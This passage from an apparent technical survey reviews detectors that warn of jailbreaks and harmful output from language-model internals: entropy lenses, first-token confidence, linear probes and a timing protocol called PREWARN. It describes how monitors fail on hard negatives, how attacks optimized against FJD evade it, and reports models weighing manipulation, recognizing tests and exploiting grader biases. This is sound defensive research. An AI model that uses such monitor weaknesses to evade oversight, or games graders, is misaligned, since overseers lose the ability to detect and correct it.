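Answer options exist only in quizzes. For free-form prompts a detector needs a summary that makes sense on any text, and one candidate is entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log₂ *p*(*v*)

The sum runs over the vocabulary. If a lens gives three words probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the entropy is about 1.2 bits, compared with about 0.16 bits for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

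In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to compute this entropy at every prompt position, at eight layers each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b. They expected the direction in which entropy changes along the prompt to be more informative than its average, and measured that direction in three ways.

Suppose a six-token prompt gives entropies of 6.0, 5.2, 5.6, 4.1 and 3.0 bits at its first five positions.

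- **Kendall's τ** compares every pair of positions. Of the ten pairs here, entropy is lower at the later position in nine and higher in one, so τ = (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8.
- **Spearman's ρ** is the correlation between position and the rank of the entropy. From lowest to highest, the entropies rank 5, 3, 4, 2 and 1. The squared differences from the positions 1 to 5 add up to 38, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 38 / (5 × 24) = −0.9.
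- **Monotonicity** is the share of single steps that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If that direction is down, three of the four steps count, which gives 0.75.

In reverse order, the same five numbers have the same average, 4.78 bits, but τ becomes +0.8 and monotonicity 0.25. A detector that looked only at the average could not tell the two prompts apart. (An appendix to the study defines monotonicity differently, as the share of the total change that goes upward, so anyone repeating the work should check the code.)

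The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and the harmless ones from UltraChat and the harmless part of WildJailbreak. About 69% of the way through each model's layers, monotonicity reached a mean AUROC over the six harmful-harmless pairings of 0.941 on both Llama and Qwen, but only 0.759 on Gemma. Kendall's τ was lower on Llama (0.798) and Qwen (0.752) but higher on Gemma (0.796), so it varied less across models.

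Nikolenko and colleagues describe the method as training-free. It requires no training of the model or the lens, but it does need labelled examples to establish whether harmful prompts tend to raise or lower entropy in a given model. Entropy on harmful prompts tended to fall in Llama and Qwen and to rise in Gemma, and the team warns that the direction may change when a developer fine-tunes the model.

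It is also unclear how much the middle layers contribute. The study concludes that the signal is concentrated there, and Kendall's τ on Llama supports this, rising from 0.60 at layer 4 to 0.84 at layer 26 before falling to 0.72 at the last layer. Monotonicity, however, was already 0.93 at layer 4 of 32 and hardly changed until layer 26. The logit lens decodes little that makes sense at layer 4, so such a strong signal there probably reflects something fairly superficial about the text. Average entropy at the last layer, which requires no lens, reached 0.91 on Llama and 0.92 on Qwen. Reading a middle layer improved on this by 0.02 to 0.03 on those two models.

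That gain requires more computation, because entropy depends on the whole vocabulary rather than a short watch list. For a model of Llama-3.1-8B's dimensions, scoring the vocabulary at one layer adds about 7.5% to the computation for the prompt, and scoring it at all eight layers adds about 60%.

### When the harmless prompts look harmful

Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced the everyday prompts with hard negatives (harmless requests that resemble harmful ones) from the JailbreakBench collection. One is about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, and another is about how to approach the immigration authorities after overstaying a visa. The mean AUROC for monotonicity fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma.

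An AUROC of 0.35 is worse than guessing. The detector's score still carried information, but it tended to be higher for harmless prompts than for harmful ones. In the worst pairing on Llama, with StrongREJECT as the harmful set, the AUROC was 0.09, so the harmless prompt had the higher score in about 91% of pairs. Any alarm threshold for that pairing would tend to flag a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones.

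Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on hard negatives from 0.35 to 0.65, but lower it on everyday prompts from 0.94 to 0.06. Real traffic contains both kinds of prompt, and an average over them can hide the poor result on hard negatives. If 90% of a service's harmless prompts were everyday ones and 10% were hard negatives, the overall AUROC on Llama would be 0.9 × 0.941 + 0.1 × 0.348, or about 0.88. The false alarms would still fall mainly on people like the nurse who asks about medical waste.

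The study's explanation is that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful. Many of the hard negatives share topics and phrasing with harmful requests. Some are questionable as harmless examples, such as a request for an email that asks a user for login details. But shared wording can explain only part of the drop in AUROC, because a detector that merely failed to distinguish the two groups would score near 0.5. A value of 0.09 requires some property that the harmless prompts have more of than the harmful ones.

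Prompt length could be that property. Suppose entropy changes by exactly 1 bit at every step and ends 3 bits below where it started. Over 9 steps, this takes six falls and three rises, a monotonicity of 0.67. Over 99 steps, it takes 51 falls and 48 rises, a monotonicity of 0.52. So for the same overall drop, shorter prompts score higher. AdvBench entries are typically one sentence long, so this would separate them from longer everyday prompts but not from the hard negatives, which also tend to be one short sentence. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that length affects entropy, and they list a comparison with simple length and topic detectors as future work. Until someone makes that comparison, counting tokens may work about as well.

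They argue that the collapse is a diagnostic result showing what the signal responds to, not a failure, and that it doesn't imply more false alarms in ordinary use, where most harmless prompts are routine. This is reasonable for a study presented as an analysis rather than a finished detector, but less reassuring for someone who wants to deploy one. The study measured only AUROC, so it gives no false-alarm rate, even for routine prompts.

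The result is also limited as evidence about harmful output, because the labels describe the prompts and the team did not check what the models would have answered. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions without chat or safety training, and the team notes that aligned models may behave differently. AdvBench consists largely of undisguised requests, such as one for instructions for hacking into a corporate network, although the team calls the harmful prompts jailbreaks.

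### Reading only the first output tokens

Two detectors from 2025 get the same kind of evidence from the output probabilities for the beginning of the response, which the model computes anyway, so they don't need access to its internal activations.

The simpler method, Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), flags a prompt if the model's most likely first token has a probability below a threshold. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, base it on the observation that jailbreaks tend to make a model less sure of its first token. FJD adds almost no computation. In the team's timing test, it lengthened a run from 394 to 396 seconds.

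FJD makes two adjustments to widen the gap in the model's confidence between jailbreaks and harmless prompts. It puts a sentence such as "You are a good Assistant" in front of the prompt, which raises confidence more on harmless prompts than on jailbreaks. It also divides the scores by a temperature chosen on training data, which can change which of two prompts gets the higher confidence. Chen and colleagues give the example of one prompt with scores of 10, 9 and 1 and another with 10, 8 and 8. Their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79 at a temperature of 1, but 0.62 and 0.58 at a temperature of 2.

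The added sentence makes a large difference. Against AutoDAN, a program that evolves readable jailbreak prompts, first-token confidence without the sentence had an AUROC of 0.89 on Llama 2 7B but only 0.17 on Vicuna 7B and 0.05 on Vicuna 13B. The Vicuna models were more confident on the jailbreaks than on harmless prompts. Adding the sentence raised the AUROC to 0.80 on Vicuna 7B and 0.94 on Vicuna 13B. This simple fix works, but first-token confidence is a fragile basis for an alarm because one sentence can reverse the signal.

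The other detector, Single Pass Detection (SPD), does use labels. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) take the scores of the 50 highest-scoring tokens at each of the first five positions of the response and convert them into negative log-probabilities. They then train a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on the resulting 250 numbers. For Llama 2, they trained it on 200 attacks and 400 harmless prompts. The fifth set of scores exists only after the model has chosen four tokens, so SPD's alarm comes slightly later than FJD's, but five tokens seldom reveal anything dangerous and a server can hold them back.

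Because SPD learns from examples, it can adapt if jailbreaks raise one model's confidence and lower another's. Its labels are also better than the entropy study's, because a separate judge model rated every attack in its data as successful against the model in question. But the data contained no failed attacks, so the results do not show whether SPD can distinguish a jailbreak that will work from one the model will refuse.

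Both teams published false-alarm rates per harmless prompt. The FJD rows are for AutoDAN attacks, and the SPD rows combine several kinds of attack.

| Detector | Model | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FJD | Llama 2 7B | 93% | 13% |
| FJD | Llama 2 13B | 96% | 10% |
| FJD | Vicuna 7B | 68% | 23% |
| FJD | Vicuna 13B | 95% | 12% |
| FJD | Guanaco 13B | 87% | 44% |
| SPD | Llama 2 7B | 99.8% | under 0.3% |
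| SPD | Vicuna 13B | 94% | about 12% |
| SPD | GPT-4 | 85% | 9.5% |

Only SPD's result on Llama 2 comes close to what a public service could tolerate. A monitor with a 12% false-alarm rate would interrupt roughly one harmless request in eight. The GPT-4 figures are rough because they come from only 40 attacks and 200 harmless prompts. OpenAI's interface returned only the top five scores per position, so Candogan and colleagues had to read 25 positions instead of five. After 25 positions, the response may already have reached its first harmful sentence.

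These rates would probably be worse on hard negatives, because the harmless prompts came from general instructions, conversations, reasoning problems and reading tests, much like the everyday prompts on which the entropy score looked so good. FJD is also vulnerable to attackers who know about it. When Chen and colleagues optimized jailbreaks against both Vicuna 7B and FJD, the AUROC fell to 0.48, no better than guessing. Attacks optimized in the same way on other models did not carry over, and FJD still detected them with an AUROC of about 0.9.

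Nobody has yet compared these output detectors with a middle-layer lens on the same prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues list this as future work. There is no good evidence yet that decoding a middle layer gives a better warning about a prompt than the output probabilities do, and the output probabilities take less compute to read.

### Alarms from words in the Jacobian lens

Confidence and entropy show that something about a prompt is unusual, but not what. The Jacobian lens can produce interpretable words, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, reports several that are relevant to safety. In tests of Claude's behaviour, the lens showed "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model was weighing a strategy, and "panic" in some stressful situations, even when the output mentioned none of this. It showed "fake" and "fictional" when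 the model seemed to recognize a test. When search results contained a prompt injection, the lens showed that the model had identified it.

The team also examined two models trained to misbehave. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in the model that exploited the biases of its grading system, and "secretly" and "trick" in the model inclined to write malicious code.

After chat training, words expressing concern about safety appeared in the lens while the model was still processing the user's message, early enough for a warning before the first token of the response. A developer could put a few such words on a watch list, score them at every position of the prompt, and use each word's highest score.

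Gurnee and colleagues report these words as findings from audits and don't give a false-alarm rate for harmless prompts. The closest evidence is their copying experiment, in which a concept almost never reached the top of the lens unless the instructions mentioned it. But that experiment used concepts such as citrus fruits and a sentence about a painting, so it gives little evidence of how often "manipulation" would appear while a model processes a question about advertising or a novel about a con artist.

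Even an accurate decoding can be a poor predictor of harm. The decoded words may identify a prompt injection that the model is about to ignore, or signal concern about a request that it is about to refuse. An alarm triggered by those words would then flag exchanges that the model handles well.

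## Classifiers trained on middle-layer activations

A probe learns from labelled examples which activations are associated with harm, without decoding them into words. Recent probes recognize harmful text about as well as separate guard models do, with far less computation. They are less reliable at predicting which harmful prompts a model will answer. In one study, a score that identified harmful prompts well tended to be lower for successful attacks than for failed ones.

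### How a probe works

Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in an activation vector *x* by a learned weight, add up the results and turn the total into a probability:

*s* = σ(*u* · *x* + *c*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

Suppose the vector has only two numbers, the weights *u* are (2, −1) and the constant *c* is −1. A prompt with the vector (1.5, 0.5) gets a total of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. A prompt with the vector (0.5, 0.5) gets −0.5 and a score of 0.38. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only *u* and *c* until the scores match the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights to reduce overfitting.

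The watch-list score from a lens is also a dot product with a fixed vector, so scoring one word takes about as much computation as running one linear probe. The lens vector comes from the model's own weights, so no examples of harm are needed, and a person can read the word that triggered an alarm. A probe learns its vector from labeled examples instead, which means it can respond to harm that no single word names, but its output is one number with no explanation.

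A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of serving a model. Decoding the whole vocabulary takes about 136,000 times as many operations as a probe for a model with *d* = 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000. A guard model about as capable as the model it monitors can double the serving cost, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a digest of recent research.

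Training a probe requires choosing the labels, the layer and the token positions. The labels matter most, because they determine what the probe learns to predict. Labelling prompts by what the user requests takes fairly little work, whereas labelling outputs as harmful requires generating a complete response to each prompt and judging it.

To choose a layer, researchers usually fit a probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on validation data. Many studies apply the probe to the vector at the last token of the prompt, which can draw on everything before it. Others average the vectors over all positions (mean pooling), which can dilute a short passage. In a 2,000-token document, a 20-token malicious instruction supplies only 1% of the vectors in the average. Taking the highest score at any position avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long harmless texts.

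### Detecting harmful text

Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024) proposed an early defence of this kind in *EEG-Defender*. At each layer, they computed one average activation for ordinary prompts and another for harmful prompts that the model had refused. The layer's classifier labels a new prompt harmful if its activation vector is closer in direction to the harmful average than to the ordinary one. EEG-Defender counts the harmful labels from the first 24 of 32 layers and refuses the request if there are more than 12 (more than 11 for Llama 2). In the first 12 layers, such classifiers were over 80% accurate on jailbreaks that the models had failed to refuse, but they were less accurate in later layers.

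The team then attacked the models with 750 jailbreak prompts, made from 50 harmful questions with ten methods. The average success rate fell from 87.3% to 8.4% on Vicuna and from 27.1% to 5.7% on Llama 2. Vicuna also refused 20 more of the 300 harmless prompts, which lowered the share it answered from 95.7% to 89.0%. Llama 2 refused six more, which lowered its share from 94.3% to 92.3%. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions with no jailbreak wording, so a detector that only recognized the odd phrasing of jailbreaks would also have done well.

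In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine activations from many layers in a detector called SIREN. They fit a linear probe to each layer's mean-pooled activations, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. They keep the activation values with the largest weights, multiply them by a factor that is higher for layers whose probes did well, and join them into one vector, which a small neural network classifies. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, SIREN scored 84.0 using 571 of 32,706 values and 85.8 using 4,214.

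These scores are macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 for the harmful class is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of harmful cases caught. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for the harmless class. For example, a monitor that catches 6 of 10 harmful responses and wrongly flags 10 of 200 harmless ones has an F1 of 46 on the harmful class and 96 on the harmless class, so its macro-F1 is 71. Someone running a monitor cannot work out its false-alarm rate from macro-F1 alone, which makes the measure inconvenient for them.

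The team compared SIREN with guard models that other developers had fine-tuned from the same base models. The table gives the average over seven benchmarks of harmful prompts and responses.

| Base model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

The comparison favours SIREN because it was trained on the training portions of the same seven benchmarks, while the team used the guard models as released. Definitions of harm differ between benchmarks, and SIREN could learn each benchmark's conventions. This probably does not fully explain its lead, because SIREN also led on a benchmark of reasoning traces that it had not trained on, by an average of 11.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter models.

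On Qwen3-4B, the best single-layer probe scored about 79 and came from the middle of the network, where probes did better than at the last layer. Most of SIREN's advantage therefore came from combining layers. Stopping the computation halfway leaves fewer layers to combine, but a later study from the same group suggests that the loss is small.

*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes TACIT, a detector that judges the complete record of an agent's messages and tool calls. TACIT feeds the record to a frozen model, which need not be the one that runs the agent, and reads its activations. It uses activations from before the final layer, but it gives a verdict only after the agent has finished.

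On Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, a linear probe did best at layer 22, with a validation macro-F1 of 80.9, compared with 79.0 at the last layer. Dropping the 14 layers above it would cut forward-pass computation by about 39%. A version that combines features from several layers scored 86.2 with access to all layers and 85.3 when limited to the first 22. Since the scores differ little, the better reason to stop at layer 22 is the reduced computation. This reduction is possible only because the model does not also write the response, which would require all 36 layers.

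TACIT is also fast because it does not generate its verdict as text. It took 40 milliseconds per record, compared with 53 for a guard that generates a two-token label and 215 for one that generates about 13 tokens.

Jiao and Anderson also fully fine-tuned the same base models on the same data, a comparison the SIREN study lacked. On six benchmarks, the plain probe scored 3.5 points below full fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B and 4.2 below it on Llama 3.1 8B. The multi-layer version scored 2.0 points above full fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B and within half a point of it on the Llama model. Reading activations therefore loses little or no accuracy compared with training a whole guard model, at least on data that resembles the training set.

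The results were much worse on unfamiliar data. When the researchers left each benchmark out of training in turn, the multi-layer version's average on Qwen3-4B fell from 86.2 to 65.7. The best released guard model scored 61.1 in this test, so the multi-layer version's lead shrank from almost 24 points to less than 5. On one benchmark, TraceSafe, the plain probe fell from 77.5 to 41.7. A developer whose agents use new tools or work under a new policy should expect results closer to these lower scores.

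### Predicting behaviour from the prompt

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes to predict what a model would do next, whereas the detectors above classify the text they are given. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on many prompts and recorded its behaviour, such as whether it refused or kept to a required format. They then trained a linear probe to predict that behaviour from the vector at the last prompt token, after layer 18 of 32. The prediction can therefore be made before the remaining layers run and before the model writes anything.

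The probe makes a prediction only when its confidence passes a threshold. Ashok and May used the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of its predictions on validation data were correct. The table shows how often the probe made a prediction on new prompts at that threshold.

| Predicted behaviour | Test prompts | Predicts | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining an unanswerable question | KnownUnknown | about 15% | about 85% |
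| Declining an unanswerable question | SelfAware | 44% | 56% |
| Refusing a malicious request | WildJailbreak | 83% | 17% |
| Breaking a required JSON format | Two sets of questions | over 8% | up to 92% |
| Breaking a required JSON format | A third set | 0% | 100% |
| Giving a low-confidence answer | Three sets of questions | about 4% | about 96% |

In the first three rows, more than 90% of the confident predictions were correct. On the JSON task, the figure fell as low as 84%, below the target. It may have missed the target because this way of choosing a threshold, unlike the risk-control methods used for early exit, doesn't account for chance variation in the validation sample.

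The same method could often predict the final answer of a model that reasons step by step. On 27 classification datasets, skipping the reasoning when the probe was confident reduced computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The probes could not predict whether the model's answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong. Ashok and May think this is because a linear probe can use only information the model already encodes, and a model that encoded information showing its answer was wrong would presumably give a different one.

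On one set of reading questions, probes on the first quarter of the question had accuracy close to chance, and accuracy jumped at the final tokens. But predictions from the first quarter had slightly higher confidence than later ones, so a monitor that scores a prompt while the user is still typing could give confident but wrong scores. The best layer varied between tasks, though early layers were generally poor.

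A later version of Ashok and May's *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports a warning system that reduced the jailbreak success rate on WildJailbreak by 91%, from 30% to 2.7%. This is a large effect for a system that acts before the first token, but it means little unless we also know the share of harmless prompts that the system blocks, because blocking every malicious-looking prompt would have reduced the rate even further.

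The drop also does not show that the probe can predict when the model will fail, because the system in the original design returns the predicted behaviour instead of running the model. If the probe wrongly predicts that the model will refuse a jailbreak, the system refuses, so the error itself prevents the harm.

Even the 90% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a rule based only on what the prompt asks for, with no information about this particular model, could come close to it. If half of the prompts are malicious, and the model answers 30% of those and all of the harmless ones, then predicting a refusal for every malicious prompt and an answer for every harmless one would be right 85% of the time.

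### Topic, intent or behaviour

A probe may give a prompt a high score because the topic is dangerous, the intent is harmful, the model is about to refuse, or the model is about to write harmful output. The table shows how four ideal probes, each responding to only one of these, would score four prompts.

| Prompt and outcome | Topic | Intent | Refusal | Harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the history of explosives, answered | high | low | low | low |
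| Question about how to kill a computer process, refused by mistake | high | low | high | low |
| Plain request for a bomb recipe, refused | high | high | high | low |
| Disguised request for a bomb recipe, answered | low | high | low | high |

Many test sets consist mainly of prompts like the one in the third row, mixed with everyday questions that all four probes would score low. On such a set, the first three probes would all appear to work very well, and the results wouldn't show how they differ. The last probe, which is the one a safety team wants, would raise no alarms.

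To test whether a probe detects harm rather than topic or wording, a researcher can keep topic and wording fixed and change only the harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts had mostly learned typical instruction patterns and trigger words. A probe trained with ordinary prompts from Dolly as its harmless class was 100% accurate on AdvBench but 27.5% accurate on a cleaned version that controlled for such patterns. On three other datasets, accuracy fell from over 99% to between 18% and 37%.

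This test also uses harmless prompts with suspicious wording. Nikolenko and colleagues' entropy-based detector failed on such prompts, and they think models process them much like harmful prompts. If so, a probe on the same activations could have the same problem.

Jiao and Anderson ran a stricter version of this test on agents. They took pairs of records with identical messages and an identical final action, but in one record the description of the tool the agent called lacked some information, which made the call unsafe. Three guard models judged these pairs no better than chance, but a single direction in the activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly in the guard models and up to 98% in general-purpose models. When Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool the agent never called, the ranking was close to chance, so the direction responds to the unsafe call rather than to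 the edit itself.

They also found that this direction was almost perpendicular to the one for harmful content. A probe trained only on harmful requests may therefore miss an agent that makes an unauthorized payment in polite language.

Separating harmfulness from refusal requires harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless prompts that it refuses. Refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones form separate clusters in a model's activations, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues point out that these clusters could reflect harmfulness, refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), they report a separate direction for each. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction can make a model classify a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing that classification.

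They found that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. Both results favour a probe that reads harmfulness, because it could still work after the model has stopped refusing. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) covers the opposite case, harmless prompts that a model refuses. The signals for recognizing harm and for writing a refusal were both stronger on these prompts than on harmless prompts that the model answered, but the recognition signal was weaker than on harmful prompts. A probe trained to predict refusals could therefore learn the model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts.

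### Recognizing an attack and predicting its success

The hardest test for an early warning is distinguishing harmful prompts that a model refuses from similar ones that it answers. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each in a plain version and inside a jailbreak wrapper. They used the same five kinds of wrapper for both groups, so the wrapper could not reveal which requests were harmful. Llama 3.1 8B responded to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as harmful or not.

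The researchers' main score uses 20 of the model's attention heads rather than the residual stream. They insert a short marker near the beginning of the prompt and measure how strongly these heads connect the end of the prompt to it. A classifier trained on labelled harmful and harmless prompts converts these values into the score. On plain prompts, the score separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.936. Attacks that wrapped the requests lowered the AUROC to 0.803 and raised the share of harmful requests that produced harmful output from 5% to 27%.

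Of the 100 wrapped harmful requests, 27 succeeded and 73 failed. The AUROC for telling these two groups apart was 0.220 (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343), which means the failed request had the higher score in about 78% of pairs of one success and one failure.

The team also set an alarm threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, though it flagged 5.7%. At this threshold, the filter blocked 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway, but only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. Of the 65 attacks that got through, 23 (35%) produced harm, compared with 27% before filtering. A looser threshold, which flagged 11.1% of harmless prompts, blocked 59 of the failures and 8 of the successes. Both thresholds are still better than no filter, and the stricter one stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as blocking 5.7% of prompts at random would have.

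A plausible reason is that the model's refusals and the score depend on much the same evidence. The model refuses obviously harmful requests, which score high, and complies when the wrapper hides the harm and the score is low. Luo and colleagues suggest something similar, but only as a hypothesis, because their experiment cannot identify the cause. Four other ways of reading the model, including one based on how likely it is to begin a refusal, also gave low AUROCs, between 0.145 and 0.248, so the result is not peculiar to the inserted marker.

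The result seems to contradict EEG-Defender, which stopped most successful attacks on Llama 2 while refusing only a few more harmless prompts. The models, attacks and signals differ, but the choice of harmless prompts may matter most. In the EEG-Defender test, only harmful requests came in jailbreak wrappers, so recognizing a wrapper was enough to tell them from harmless ones. Luo and colleagues measured how much such a shortcut can help. Their score had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89 when they encoded only the harmful prompts, using simple schemes such as base64, but 0.50 to 0.52 when they encoded the harmless prompts too.

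The activations contain information about whether an attack will work. A classifier trained on the same internal features, but with the actual outcomes as labels, had an AUROC of 0.930 on wrapped harmful requests and 0.875 on a kind of wrapper it had not trained on. In a separate experiment on WildJailbreak prompts, it reached 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words in the prompt. Part of what it learns is therefore available from the prompt's wording alone.

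These numbers are based on only 27 successful attacks, and a second judge model labeled only 14 of them as successful. With the second judge's labels, the outcome-trained classifier's AUROC fell to 0.883, while the original score's stayed at 0.220. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work on the same Llama model in which probes trained on success labels did worse than chance on new families of attack.

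Outcome labels also do not carry over between models. The same 100 wrapped requests produced harmful output 27 times from Llama, 70 times from Mistral and 10 times from Qwen. No score that depends only on the prompt can predict all three results. A developer who wants to forecast a model's harmful output has to collect responses from that model, and should probably do so again after each update.

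## Warning before the harm begins, while the response is being written

A monitor that scores every token as the model writes it can use the start of the response as well as the prompt. The best evidence that this can give early warning comes from a different kind of failure, in which the response gets stuck in a repetition loop. On two of three models, the median first alarm came more than 100 tokens before the loop began. Several monitors cut off harmful responses partway through, but apparently no study has measured, at a fixed false-alarm rate, how often they do so before the harm begins.

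### How equal scores can hide a late alarm

A token-by-token monitor raises an alarm when a token's score first reaches a threshold. To compute AUROC, researchers usually represent each response by its highest token score, regardless of where that token appears.

Suppose a 100-token response turns harmful at token 61, and three monitors each raise an alarm when their score reaches 0.5. The table gives each monitor's score in successive stretches of the response.

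| Monitor | 1–20 | 21–40 | 41–60 | 61–80 | 81–100 | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 40 tokens before the harm |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | on the first harmful token |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 20 tokens after the harm begins |

All three monitors' scores peak at 0.9. If the monitors behave this way on every harmful response and never score a harmless one above 0.4, each has an AUROC of 1, even though only monitor A gives a warning before the harm begins.

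De Negri and colleagues showed the same thing with real probes by rearranging their scores. In one version they shuffled the scores within each response, and in another they kept only the highest score and set the rest to the minimum. Both versions have the same AUROC as the original probe. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless responses, the first alarm came before the onset in 95% to 96% of the flagged failures in the shuffled version, and in 1% to 2% in the highest-score version. Nobody could deploy the shuffled version, because it moves scores from late in the response to the beginning.

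### The PREWARN protocol

To measure timing, De Negri and colleagues introduced a protocol called PREWARN in November 2026. It has three steps:

1. Choose a false-alarm budget, such as 5% of harmless responses, and find the lowest threshold that stays within it on validation data.
2. Run the monitor on new responses without changing the threshold.
3. Compare its alarms with the labelled onset of each failure.

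For example, a 5% limit on false alarms allows ten of 200 harmless validation responses to raise an alarm. The developer takes the highest score in each response and sets the threshold just above the eleventh-highest of these. If a missed failure is worse than a false alarm, as it may be with harmful content, the developer can set the threshold to meet a target miss rate instead.

The protocol then reports the detection rate, which is the share of failing responses that trigger an alarm at any point, and the early-warning rate, which is the share of those alarms that come before the onset. It also reports the lead, which is the median distance between the first alarm and the onset, and warning coverage, which is the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that the monitor flags.

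None of these metrics is enough alone. A monitor that raises an alarm on only one failure in 20 could still have an early-warning rate of 100%, and one that flags tokens everywhere will have high warning coverage. Even random alarms sometimes come before the onset, especially when the onset is late. The protocol therefore includes a monitor that flags tokens at random within the same budget, and an early-warning rate is meaningful only if it exceeds that monitor's rate.

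### Results on repetition loops

De Negri and colleagues tested the protocol on repetition loops, not on harmful content. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Another language model marked where each loop began, and people checked the labels in the test data. They found that in ten responses from Apertus, one of the three models, the labeling model had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late, which could make an alarm raised inside the loop look like a warning.

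Each probe was a linear classifier on one early or middle layer, trained to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset. The table gives each probe's early-warning rate at three budgets, with the rate for random alarms in parentheses. The last column applies the 5% threshold to programming and medical prompts from two sources not used in training or calibration.

| Model | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget | 5% budget, new sources |
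|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 43% (22%) | 66% (25%) | 75% (28%) | 46% (22%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% (32%) | 59% (34%) | 72% (37%) | 20% (14%) |
| Mistral 7B | 8% (15%) | 26% (17%) | 38% (20%) | 12% (20%) |

At the 5% budget, the median first alarm came 172 tokens before the onset on Apertus and 137 tokens before it on Llama, but 108 tokens after it on Mistral. At the speed that Kavumba and colleagues measured for a Llama model of this size, writing 137 tokens takes about 1.3 seconds.

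The warning largely disappeared at the 1% budget. The median first alarm came after the onset on all three models, and on Llama and Mistral the probes gave early warning less often than random alarms did. They still detected most loops, so they were useful mainly for detection. A public service may well need a budget below 1%.

On the new sources, the median first alarm again came after the onset on all three models. The probes raised alarms on only about 0.3% of harmless responses there, far below the 5% budget, so the threshold was stricter than intended. The early-warning rates resemble those in the 1% column. Recalibrating on harmless responses from the new sources might recover some of the lost warning, but the study did not test this.

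The researchers also trained adapted probes, which add small trainable changes to the model's layers below the probe. The model writing the response must stay unchanged, so an adapted probe needs a second pass through those layers. On Apertus, at the same layer as the original probes, the adapted probes raised warning coverage from 19% to 52% but raised the early-warning rate only from 66% to 70%. Many of the extra flags came long before the onset, in responses that already had an early alarm. Across the adapted and original probes on Apertus and Llama, the median lead at each model's selected layers ranged from 137 to 232 tokens.

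Adapted probes did better on the new sources, but not consistently. When one of them, on Llama, flagged a loop, the warning came before the loop began 95% of the time in programming answers but only 2% of the time in medical answers.

Some of the warning may also come from the length of the response. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a harmless response would have ended, so a probe that partly tracks position could appear to predict them. On Llama, the adapted probes flagged long harmless responses about as often as they flagged text well before a loop.

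Activations seemed to contain information that simpler signals lacked. At the 5% budget, none of six untrained rules, such as counting repeated phrases or averaging the model's confidence, warned much more often than random alarms. But the researchers did not compare the probes with a text classifier trained on the same onset labels, so it is unclear whether a monitor needs the activations.

### Choosing a layer for early warning

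On Apertus, accuracy on whole responses would have been a poor guide to the best layer for early warning. Whole-response AUROC stayed above 0.96 at every layer, but warning coverage was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst.

De Negri and colleagues also compared 27 ways of training a probe. They ranked the probes on validation data, once by AUROC and once by warning coverage, and checked how well each ranking predicted warning coverage on test data. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.33 for the AUROC ranking and 0.94 for the warning coverage ranking. At layer 15, the probe chosen by AUROC had less than a third of the adapted probe's coverage.

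The procedure should carry over to harmful content, but the lead times probably won't. Most of the harmful responses that Kavumba and colleagues tested turn unsafe in their first sentence, so there aren't 256 tokens before the harm begins in which to give a warning.

### Stopping a harmful response partway

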